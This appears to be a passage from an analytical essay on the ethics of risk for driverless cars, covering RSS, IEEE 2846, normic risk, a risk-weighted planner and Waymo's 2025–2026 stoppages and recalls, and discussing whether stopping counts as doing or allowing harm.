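The drawback of this change is that the number of people hurt no longer decides whether a car is safe. Suppose one model of car has ten collisions in a million trips, all of them other people's fault, while another has four, one of them its own fault. The first model passes under RSS and the second fails, even though the second has fewer collisions. The duty to avoid other people's accidents reduces this problem, but it applies only when the car still has room to act.

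Choosing the numbers also involves probability. A regulator who sets b<sub>max</sub> at 8 m/s² presumably knows that a few cars will brake harder and has decided that they are rare enough to ignore. That is a judgement about acceptable risk, although the regulator makes it once for all cars and the planner receives only the resulting limit. Perception adds another probability, since a camera may miss a pedestrian. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set a target of one fatality per billion hours for the whole system, including sensing errors.

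### What counts as reasonably foreseeable

IEEE, a professional body for engineers, issued the standard IEEE 2846 in April 2022 and lists it as active. The standard covers what developers of driverless cars must assume about other road users. According to IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), it sets a minimum list of assumptions, with bounds, about reasonably foreseeable behaviour. Weast's example is a car following another on a highway, where the right gap depends on how hard the front car might brake.

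The list is a minimum, so developers may prepare for more unusual behaviour but may not ignore anything on it. The standard applies to models, such as RSS, that developers use to judge whether a manoeuvre is safe. It does not cover errors in perception and prediction and, according to IEEE's working-group page, it does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. A companion guide, IEEE 3321, helps developers decide which assumptions apply to a scene, update them as the scene changes and check the values they have chosen.

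IEEE (2026) reported in May that an amendment to the standard, IEEE 2846a, extends it to more scenarios and more kinds of road user. The approved draft was already on sale, and the group expected to issue the final text over the summer. In late July its website still listed the amendment as pending publication.

The people who decide what is foreseeable have an interest in the answer. If the list included more kinds of behaviour, driverless cars would have to drive more cautiously and their makers would face blame more often. In May 2026 the working group had eight active voting members, all companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Uber and Nvidia. The US transport department sometimes attends as an observer. In 2022, when the group finished the original standard, its members included universities and governments. Companies know a lot about how people drive, but pedestrians whose behaviour falls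 outside the list have had little say in it.

### Harm that would need explaining

The philosopher Martin Smith takes a similar approach to RSS, trying to identify which dangers matter without setting a limit on probability. Such a limit can't distinguish making toast from firing one of 100,000 revolvers at a sleeping neighbour, so he measures risk differently.

If the neighbour were shot, nobody would ask how that could have happened, since the bullet had to be somewhere and the chamber that fired was as normal a place as any other. If he died in a fire because the man next door made toast, we would want to know what went wrong, such as faulty wiring or a gas leak, and why the man didn't put the fire out. For Smith, harm is abnormal to the extent that it needs this kind of special explanation, and the more abnormal the harm would be, the lower the "normic" risk of the act.

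Smith ranks scenarios by how abnormal they are, with the most normal at rank 0. If the neighbour dies in some of the most normal scenarios in which the man fires the revolver, the death has an abnormality of 0 and the normic risk is as high as it can be. Adding empty revolvers lowers the probability of death but leaves the normic risk unchanged. A death from making toast has a much higher rank. Smith proposes that people have a right only against high normic risks, where the abnormality of the harm is below some threshold. On this view, making toast infringes nobody's rights, and careful driving doesn't seem to either.

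Smith offers a tentative reason for basing a right on normality. If the toaster starts a fire, the death depends partly on wiring that the man knew nothing about, so he isn't fully responsible for it. If he shoots the neighbour, he is fully responsible, no matter how many revolvers he had to choose from. RSS excuses a car on similar grounds. If the car followed the rules and an accident still happened, there must be some further explanation, such as a driver ahead who braked harder than anyone should.

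But RSS and Smith's account can disagree. Suppose people leaving a station regularly cross against the red light. RSS allows a car with a green light to assume that someone on the pavement will stay there. If that person steps out too late for the car to stop, the car isn't responsible. In Smith's terms, a collision there might need hardly any special explanation, because everyone who uses the crossing knows that people cross on red. Those pedestrians could then have a right against a car passing at full speed, even though they broke the rules.

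On Smith's account, small normic risks also don't add up across people the way probabilities do. If it would be fairly normal for somebody in the group to be harmed, there must be a particular person for whom it would be fairly normal too.

That has an awkward consequence in the case of the man who dumps a chemical in a river. Smith imagines that a high fence and penalties for trespassing keep the people downstream away from the water. The normic risk is then low, because if anyone were poisoned, we would need an explanation of how they got past the fence. Yet the chance that at least one of them is harmed could be almost two in three. On Smith's account, the man might not infringe anyone's rights by dumping the chemical.

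Raising the threshold of abnormality would protect the people downstream, but Smith points out that it would also turn more everyday activities into infringements, until the paralysis returned. He also mentions the option of recognising a right against high probabilities as well as one against high normic risks. This would help in some cases but bring back the difficulty of choosing a probability.

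### A maximum acceptable risk

The planner by Geisslinger and colleagues keeps probability and adds a measure of injury. It assigns each candidate path a separate risk for every road user it has detected:

R = max(p × H)

p is the probability that this person is in a collision at a given moment, and H is the harm the collision would do, from 0 for none to 1 for the worst. The planner takes the highest value along the path instead of adding up the values from each moment.

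To estimate H, it first calculates how much the crash would change each party's speed. If a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a standing child who weighs 30 kilograms, the child's speed changes by about 9.8 metres per second and the car's by only 0.2. A formula based on US crash records then converts this change into a probability of serious injury, with separate versions for people inside and outside vehicles. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately leave out personal characteristics such as age and gender.

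The maximum acceptable risk, R<sub>max</sub>, limits the chance of a collision multiplied by its harm (p × H), so a car that might otherwise freeze can make a path acceptable by reducing either one. Suppose R<sub>max</sub> is 0.1 per cent and a car has a 0.2 per cent chance of hitting a cyclist. If the harm at full speed would be 0.8, R is 0.16 per cent and the path fails. If the car slows down so that the harm would be 0.3, R falls to 0.06 per cent and the path passes, even if a collision is no less likely. If the limit applied to p alone, slowing down would help only if it made a collision less likely.

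Among the paths that pass, the planner chooses the one with the lowest total cost:

J<sub>total</sub> = J<sub>risk</sub> + J<sub>comfort</sub> + J<sub>mobility</sub>

The mobility term penalises slow progress, so even a risk below the maximum has to be worth taking, as on the philosophers' threshold view.

The risk cost combines four principles, each with a weight w:

J<sub>risk</sub> = w<sub>B</sub>J<sub>B</sub> + w<sub>E</sub>J<sub>E</sub> + w<sub>M</sub>J<sub>M</sub> − w<sub>B</sub>J<sub>R</sub>

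- J<sub>B</sub>, the Bayes principle, is the average risk to all road users.
- J<sub>E</sub>, the equality principle, is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
- J<sub>M</sub>, the maximin principle, is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ (gamma).
- J<sub>R</sub>, the responsibility principle, reduces the weight of risks to people who are responsible for them.

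The principles can pull in different directions. Suppose a car can pass close to a cyclist or swing out towards oncoming traffic:

| Path | Risk to passengers | Risk to cyclist | Average | Difference | Greatest possible harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pass close | 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.05% | 0.08% | 0.4 |
| Swing out | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0% | 0.7 |

The Bayes principle favours passing close, and the equality principle favours swinging out. Maximin also favours passing close, because a head-on crash would be worse. With equal weights and γ at 1, maximin alone determines the choice, because its values, 0.4 and 0.7, are hundreds of times larger than the other figures. With γ at 30, the maximin terms almost vanish and the car swings out. The value of γ, which looks like a technical detail, therefore determines whether the cyclist or the passengers bear more of the risk.

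The responsibility principle gives each person a number r between 0 and 1 and subtracts that share of their risk. This adds fault to a system that otherwise relies on probability and harm. Someone who breaks a traffic rule gets a higher r, and drivers always get a small one because heavy vehicles make the road more dangerous. Geisslinger and colleagues never let r reach 1, so the planner still counts some of the risk to the person at fault. They also intend the planner never to aim at increasing anyone's risk for its own sake.

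The formula as printed doesn't quite ensure this, because the Bayes term J<sub>B</sub> is an average but the responsibility term J<sub>R</sub> is a plain sum. With ten road users and an r of 0.5, J<sub>B</sub> adds a tenth of a person's risk and J<sub>R</sub> subtracts half of it, so together they would reward a higher risk to that person. Presumably J<sub>R</sub> should also be an average.

R<sub>max</sub> is a strict limit only when the car has an acceptable path. When no path qualifies, the planner falls back on J<sub>risk</sub> alone, and someone may face a risk above R<sub>max</sub>. But if the car is behind a cyclist and overtaking would be too risky, the planner cannot choose to overtake, because staying behind is still acceptable.

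### Who bore the risk in 2,000 scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with a "selfish" one, which minimised only the risk to its own car, and a standard one, which ignored risk. They ran all three in 2,000 simulated scenarios on city streets, country roads and motorways in the United States, Europe and China. Some scenarios came from recorded traffic, and the researchers designed others to be dangerous. They weighted the principles equally but left out responsibility, because the simulated road users could not react to the car.

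Most of the risks were close to zero, so the researchers looked at the 100 highest for each group of road users. Both planners that considered risk lowered it for everybody. The ethical planner exposed its own passengers to only slightly more risk than the selfish one did, but it exposed other people to much less, especially pedestrians and cyclists.

The simulated accidents supported this less clearly, because total harm to pedestrians and cyclists was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the similarity to the small number of accidents and to inaccuracies in their risk model. They analyse risks and accidents but not journey times, so the results don't show how much the ethical planner's caution slowed the car.

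They suggest that the safety of human drivers gives a first indication of where to set R<sub>max</sub>, but that the public will probably want driverless cars to be considerably safer. Speed limits already balance danger against traffic flow in a similar way, without making the risk explicit. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) builds on this work with a planner that can switch between minimising the risk to its own car and to any other road user.

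Declaring a risk acceptable means accepting that cars working as intended will hurt some people. The same happens under RSS, but those injuries count as someone else's fault.

### A child behind a parked car

Suppose a car is driving at 10 metres per second along a street lined with parked cars. A child runs out 12 metres ahead and stops in its path. The car takes half a second to respond, then brakes at 6 m/s² and hits the child at 4 metres per second. At an initial speed of 8 metres per second, it would have stopped nearly 3 metres short of the child.

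Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues discuss a child hidden in this way, and say the car may assume that a hidden pedestrian won't suddenly jump out. RSS requires a car to prepare for hidden road users, but only for those who behave reasonably, so it doesn't require the car to slow to 8 metres per second. Once the car can see the child it must brake, and if it brakes properly and still hits her, it isn't responsible.

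They are much more cautious about pedestrians the car can see. They say a car should not enter the path of someone running along a residential street at 10 kilometres an hour if the runner is less than about 15 metres away, although the settings they give seem to produce a distance nearer 5. A running child gets less protection when a parked car hides her, even though she is in most danger then.

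This fits poorly with their aim of matching how people understand reasonable care. A careful driver slows down outside a school at home time because children do run out, and it would be strange to say that a six-year-old who does so is at fault for behaving unreasonably. Regulators could fix this by assuming a higher speed for hidden pedestrians near schools, since RSS allows the assumptions to vary by place. But a car that had to rule out any collision with a running child could hardly pass a parked vehicle at all, because even at walking pace it might hit a child who appeared right in front of the bumper.

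The planner by Geisslinger and colleagues calculates risks only for road users it has detected, so the hidden child adds nothing to J<sub>risk</sub> until she comes into view. Engineers could add an imaginary child behind each parked car, with a small probability of running into the road. This would favor slowing down, but how much the car slowed would depend on that probability and on the weight of the mobility term.

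Once the child appears, the car may have no acceptable path left. Suppose braking in a straight line would expose her to a 9 per cent risk and endanger nobody else. Swerving would spare her but expose the car's passengers and an oncoming driver to a 4 per cent risk each. The average risk over the three parties is 3 per cent for braking and about 2.7 per cent for swerving, so a car following only the Bayes principle would swerve.

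The responsibility principle can reverse this. If the planner assigns the child half the responsibility for running into the road, and J<sub>R</sub> is an average, her risk counts as 4.5 per cent. The average for braking then falls to 1.5 per cent, so the car brakes and probably hits her. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that the software can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one running for his life. A child's age matters at least as much to how far we can blame her, but their harm model deliberately ignores age, and their responsibility principle doesn't account for it either.

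An RSS car would also brake, but for a different reason. It may swerve to avoid somebody else's accident only if it can do so without causing another, and it can't move into the path of an oncoming car to lower the average risk slightly.

On Smith's account, the answer depends on the street. A child running onto a motorway would call for an explanation, but a child running into the road outside a school at home time would need little explanation, so driving past the school at 10 metres per second might expose her to a high normic risk and infringe her right. This is closer to what we expect of human drivers than either engineering proposal, but it would be difficult to program because Smith gives no method for calculating how abnormal an accident would be. People could reasonably disagree, for example, about a residential street on a Saturday afternoon.

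On quiet streets where it would be abnormal for a child to run out, small risks add up across a fleet. Suppose the chance of hitting a child is one in ten million for each parked car, and a fleet passes 100 million of them a year. About ten children a year will be hit. The cars may all be blameless under RSS, each risk will be far below any R<sub>max</sub> that allows cars to drive, and on Smith's account no child's right has been infringed. If driving slightly slower would halve the collisions, only the ethical planner's cost function would count that in favour of slowing down, and only after engineers had added the hidden children to it.

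## Robotaxis that stop in traffic

A fleet of driverless cars could hit fewer children by driving more slowly, and would hit none if every car stayed still. Stopping therefore looks like a safe default for a car that doesn't know what to do, although somebody else may run into it. Waymo, the Alphabet company that leads the American robotaxi business, has a long enough record to test this. Its cars have held up traffic and an ambulance by stopping, and have also failed to stop when they should have, driving into floodwater and into freeway lanes that were closed.

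### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights at major junctions. In *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, Mijares Torres (2025) describes videos of several robotaxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes request confirmation before they go. So many did this at once that the requests backed up, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

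Requests for remote help can back up quickly. Suppose ten remote staff take 30 seconds over each request, so they can answer 20 a minute. If 15 requests arrive a minute, hardly any car waits long. If 30 arrive a minute, 100 cars are waiting after ten minutes, and the last of them will wait five minutes for an answer.

Waymo says it introduced the checks that led to these stops "out of an abundance of caution" when it had few cars on the road. It doesn't mention lost connections or a limit ε on collision risk, so there is no evidence that the cars froze because every path exceeded that limit.

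During the power cut, the company suspended service in the area, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. It then began giving its cars information about power cuts so that they would cross dark junctions "more decisively". That could mean the cars now estimate the danger more accurately or cross when the risk is slightly higher.

Some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company treats each car as independent. Dozens of cars waiting for advice at neighbouring junctions can close a district, even though a single car waiting a minute does little harm. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, says in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over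 Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake.

### An ambulance in Austin

In the early hours of 1 March 2026, a gunman killed three people and injured 15 others outside a bar in Austin, Texas. A Waymo car on its way to pick up a passenger stopped across a nearby street and blocked an ambulance, which had to take another route. Roger Patterson, a commander in the local ambulance service, described the incident to two city council committees on 29 April, according to the Austin Chronicle.

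Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that its car had met a blocked road and begun a U-turn, then "briefly yielded" when another ambulance appeared halfway through the turn (*Austin 6th Street shooting*). *Video shows Waymo robo-taxi stopped in the road blocking first responders* (Natario, 2026) reports that the delay lasted more than a minute and that a police officer got into the car to tell the operator it had to move. The car then drove into a parking garage, according to *Incident 1543* (AI Incident Database, 2026).

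If Waymo's explanation is right, the car blocked one ambulance because it was giving way to another. Stopping for an ambulance is normally correct, but not halfway through a U-turn in a street that a second ambulance needs.

The ambulance service said the delay had no significant effect on patients, but the authorities in Austin still told Waymo they were worried about how driverless cars had behaved during the emergency. Their complaint doesn't depend on whether anybody died because of the delay. The ambulance crew had another way round, but the software had not made sure of that before the car stopped.

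California has since introduced rules that give emergency services more control. According to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, companies must answer calls from police, firefighters and other emergency officials within 30 seconds, and officials can order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. The rules took effect on 1 July 2026, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. They don't apply in Texas, and a two-minute deadline is little help to a crew that unexpectedly finds a car in its way.

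Three days after that date, Waymo cars disrupted traffic during San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists the disruption among the company's software problems but gives no more specific cause. The three cases therefore support different conclusions:

| Stop | Known cause | Did caution cause it? |
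|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 20 December 2025 | Cars waited for confirmation at dark signals and requests piled up | Yes, by Waymo's account |
| Austin, 1 March 2026 | Blocked road, then yielding to an ambulance during a U-turn | Partly |
| San Francisco, 4 July 2026 | Not established | Unknown |

Nothing published about these stops shows that a collision limit or a lost connection caused any of them. The stops are still evidence of how stopping affects other people.

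### Cars that should have stayed still

Programming cars to get out of the way of emergency vehicles would be an obvious response to the Austin incident. But Waymo's cars already had features to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles, and those features caused a different danger in 2025.

Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing, because children may be crossing. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, Waymo explains why some of its cars set off again too early. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then drove on because the software wrongly identified them as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations connected with this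 behaviour but no collisions. With its fix, the software no longer ranks avoiding obstruction above staying stopped for the bus.

A rule against blocking people can make a car move when moving is dangerous. No evidence shows that the fix contributed to the Austin incident four months later, but the two cases require opposite behavior. A designer who makes cars clear the road faster for an ambulance also has to make sure they don't drive past a school bus to do so.

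Reordering the priorities may not have been enough. In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 Waymo cars after more cases of them passing stopped school buses. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* says that most of the violations happened after Waymo reported fixing the problem.

Waymo's other recent recalls also concern cars that kept moving:

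| Recall | Systems or cars covered | Failure |
|---|---:|---|
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | Cars slowed for deep water but might not stop |
| Freeway construction zones, July 2026 | 3,871 | Cars entered closed zones at speed |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars entered closed lanes and kept driving |
| Hand signals at junctions, November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars might set off after losing sight of an officer |

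The flood recall followed a single event on 20 April 2026, when an empty car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and went in at a lower speed. It needed to stop before the edge, because a car can lose control in deep water. Slowing down made little sense here, though it is often a sensible compromise when a danger is uncertain.

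Avoiding other hazards sometimes led Waymo's cars into construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cases of cars entering these zones in Phoenix in April and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. In the Bay Area, the cars drove between the cones into closed lanes because the software had given too much priority to other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo updated the software in June and resumed freeway trips on 25 June.

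### California's freeway ban

The problem returned on 5 November 2026, when three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that another tried to overtake highway patrol cars on Interstate 280 the next day. The patrol was running a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that officers do this by weaving slowly across every lane with their lights on, so that nobody behind can pass. The robotaxi briefly drove onto the shoulder to get round them.

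California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called them an "imminent hazard" because they kept driving into places where people were working, even after corrections following the May incidents. Waymo then stopped its freeway service in the other states too.

Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. The first covers 11 entries into closed lanes since 1 October, none of which caused a collision or an injury. Waymo had tried on 6 November to keep its cars away from closed lanes, but three of the 11 entries came three days later, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. As of 30 November, the company still had no final remedy and was keeping its cars off freeways (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). It had handled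 flooded roads similarly, by not sending cars out where and when flooding was likely. Both measures resemble Frozone's detours, applied to a whole fleet.

The second recall concerns a crash that TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* dates to 8 May. A police officer directing traffic at a junction signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. When the junction looked clear, the car drove in and collided with another vehicle. A crash report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) describes what may well be the same collision. In that report, the crash happened in Austin, the Waymo was travelling at 8 miles an hour, and nobody was reported injured. Waymo finished updating its software on 6 November.

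A human driver in that position would remember the officer and wait. The Waymo car stopped for the signal but drove on once it could no longer see it. Its default was to move, even though staying stopped would have been safer here.

### What the crash figures leave out

Waymo can reply that its cars are still much safer than human drivers. The company claims 95 per cent fewer serious crashes and 82 per cent fewer crashes that cause injury. In the summer it claimed a thirteenfold reduction (about 92 per cent) in crashes with serious injuries or worse, over more than 170 million miles, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*.

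These are the company's own comparisons, but other evidence is consistent with them. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) analysed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. Accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles still tripled in 2025 because its fleet grew. Federal investigators are also looking into a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica.

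None of this shows how much harm the cars do by standing still. If a car delays an ambulance without hitting anything, the delay doesn't appear in crash statistics. Suppose a city's robotaxis cause 20 fewer serious injuries a year than human drivers would, but hold up 1,000 ambulances for a minute each. If a minute's delay causes a death on one call in 500, the fleet causes two deaths that the crash statistics don't include. The fleet might still be worth having, but its owner couldn't show this from crash statistics alone.

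The published evidence establishes that the stops in San Francisco and Austin caused congestion and delayed an ambulance, but it doesn't establish any resulting death or injury. These effects show that stopping can put people at risk, but not how often it hurts them.

### When a stop is a minimal risk condition

SAE International, which publishes vehicle standards, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A car that drives without anyone ready to take over must be able to reach this state by itself, for instance after a sensor fails.

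Under SAE's definition, a car can reach a minimal risk condition by stopping in its lane, moving out of traffic before it stops, or returning to its depot. The safest option depends on the road and on what has gone wrong.

Suppose a car's front camera fails on a fast road, 100 metres before a lay-by. If it stops in its lane and waits ten minutes for help, it has a 2 per cent chance of being hit from behind. If it crawls to the lay-by using its other sensors, it has a 0.5 per cent chance of a collision on the way and almost none once it has parked. Crawling is safer over the ten minutes, but a planner that looks only five seconds ahead could miss this, as in the hospital corridor.

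Moving out of the way can also be the wrong choice. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, then a rival of Waymo. The robotaxi hit her and stopped with her underneath it. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. The safest choice would have been to stay where it had first stopped, even though that was in a live lane. Cruise has since lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator, according to a briefing paper from the California State Assembly.

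The standard also leaves a gap in cases like the ones in San Francisco and Austin. A car waiting for confirmation at a dark traffic light hasn't failed or given up its trip, so arguably it isn't yet required to reach a minimal risk condition. And because the definition concerns the risk of a crash, a car can satisfy it while blocking an ambulance's only route to a hospital and putting the patient in serious danger.

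### Doing harm and allowing it

Engineers may still feel that it is morally better for a car to stop than to move. A car that drives on and hits somebody has injured them, while one that stands still and an ambulance arrives late seems only to have failed to help. Many deontologists accept the general principle that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it.

Philippa Foot describes two cases in which people are driving to save five others from a rising tide. In the first, they hear of a single person in danger elsewhere and leave him to die, because the five would die if they stopped to help him. In the second, the single person is trapped on a narrow road, and they can reach the five only by driving over him. Foot thought they may leave the man in the first case but may not run him over in the second, although one person dies and five live in both.

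Stopping doesn't always count as allowing harm, because people can do harm without moving. A man who parks his van across the doors of a fire station and sits in it while a house burns down harms the people in the house, as well as failing to help them. If stopping always counted as allowing harm, this principle would support braking as the default for any car with no acceptable path.

To work out what the distinction consists in, Jonathan Bennett described a man in a room full of floating metallic dust. If the man keeps perfectly still, the dust will settle and complete an electrical circuit that sets off an explosion. Almost any movement would stir the air and prevent it. Bennett's test is to consider how many of the ways a person could have moved would have led to the same result. Nearly all of the man's possible movements would have prevented the explosion, so by this test he brings it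 about by keeping still.

The test gives odd results for cars. If a robotaxi is standing across a wide street, most movements might open a gap for an ambulance, so the test counts stopping as doing harm. In a narrow street, most movements would leave the way blocked, so the test counts stopping as only allowing harm. The width of the street seems a poor basis for a moral difference. Bennett thought that the distinction between doing and allowing harm, once made clear, had no moral importance of its own.

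### Who was going to help the patient?

Frances Kamm offers a more useful test. She argues that someone who is merely allowed to die loses only what they would have had through the help of the person who let them die. For example, a swimmer whom a passer-by fails to rescue would also have drowned if the passer-by had never come to the beach.

The patients in Austin were expecting help from an ambulance crew, and the ambulance could have driven straight through if the Waymo robotaxi had never entered the street. The car was therefore more like someone who stands in a lifeguard's way than like the passer-by who fails to rescue the swimmer.

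The gunman, not the car, had injured the patients, which is a reason to say the car only allowed harm. But if a patient had died because of the delay, the obstruction would have been more than a failure to help, despite the gunman's guilt. Matthew Hanser argued in 1999 that preventing somebody from being saved is neither killing nor letting die, but a separate category. This seems right about the robotaxi. We would normally judge blocking an ambulance less severely than shooting the patient, especially when nobody meant to do it, but it still needs more justification than declining to help.

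How the car came to be in the way also matters. If a robotaxi is parked legally at the kerb and blocks an ambulance only because a lorry has overturned beside it, we could reasonably say that the car allows the delay if it fails to move. The Waymo car drove into the street and turned across it. It had a good reason to turn, but because its own movement blocked the street, it had a stronger duty to clear the way than a bystander would. Drivers also have a legal duty to make way for emergency vehicles, and a driver who neglects that duty, like a lifeguard who neglects his, can't excuse himself by pointing out that he did nothing.

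A robotaxi can't owe anybody a duty, so these duties fall on the company. The company's position is even harder to describe as an omission, because somebody wrote the instruction to wait for confirmation and somebody decided how many staff would answer the requests. Warren Quinn, another philosopher who defended the distinction, discussed a train running on automatic control towards a man trapped on the track. If the person in charge does nothing, the train will go on to rescue five people. Quinn thought that if the person in charge leaves the brakes off because they want the train to continue, its movement counts as their own action. A company that wants its cars to wait in uncertain situations could likewise be responsible for the waiting as its own action, although this is less certain because Quinn's train is moving and the car is stationary.

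If that is right, an absolute constraint against doing harm does not automatically permit stopping. A constraint that also covers risks, and counts preventing a rescue as doing harm, would forbid a robotaxi both to drive on when it might hit a pedestrian and to stop where it might block an ambulance. A supporter of the constraint could reply that blocking is the lesser wrong. That will usually favour stopping on a quiet street, but it may not outside a hospital or a few minutes after a shooting.
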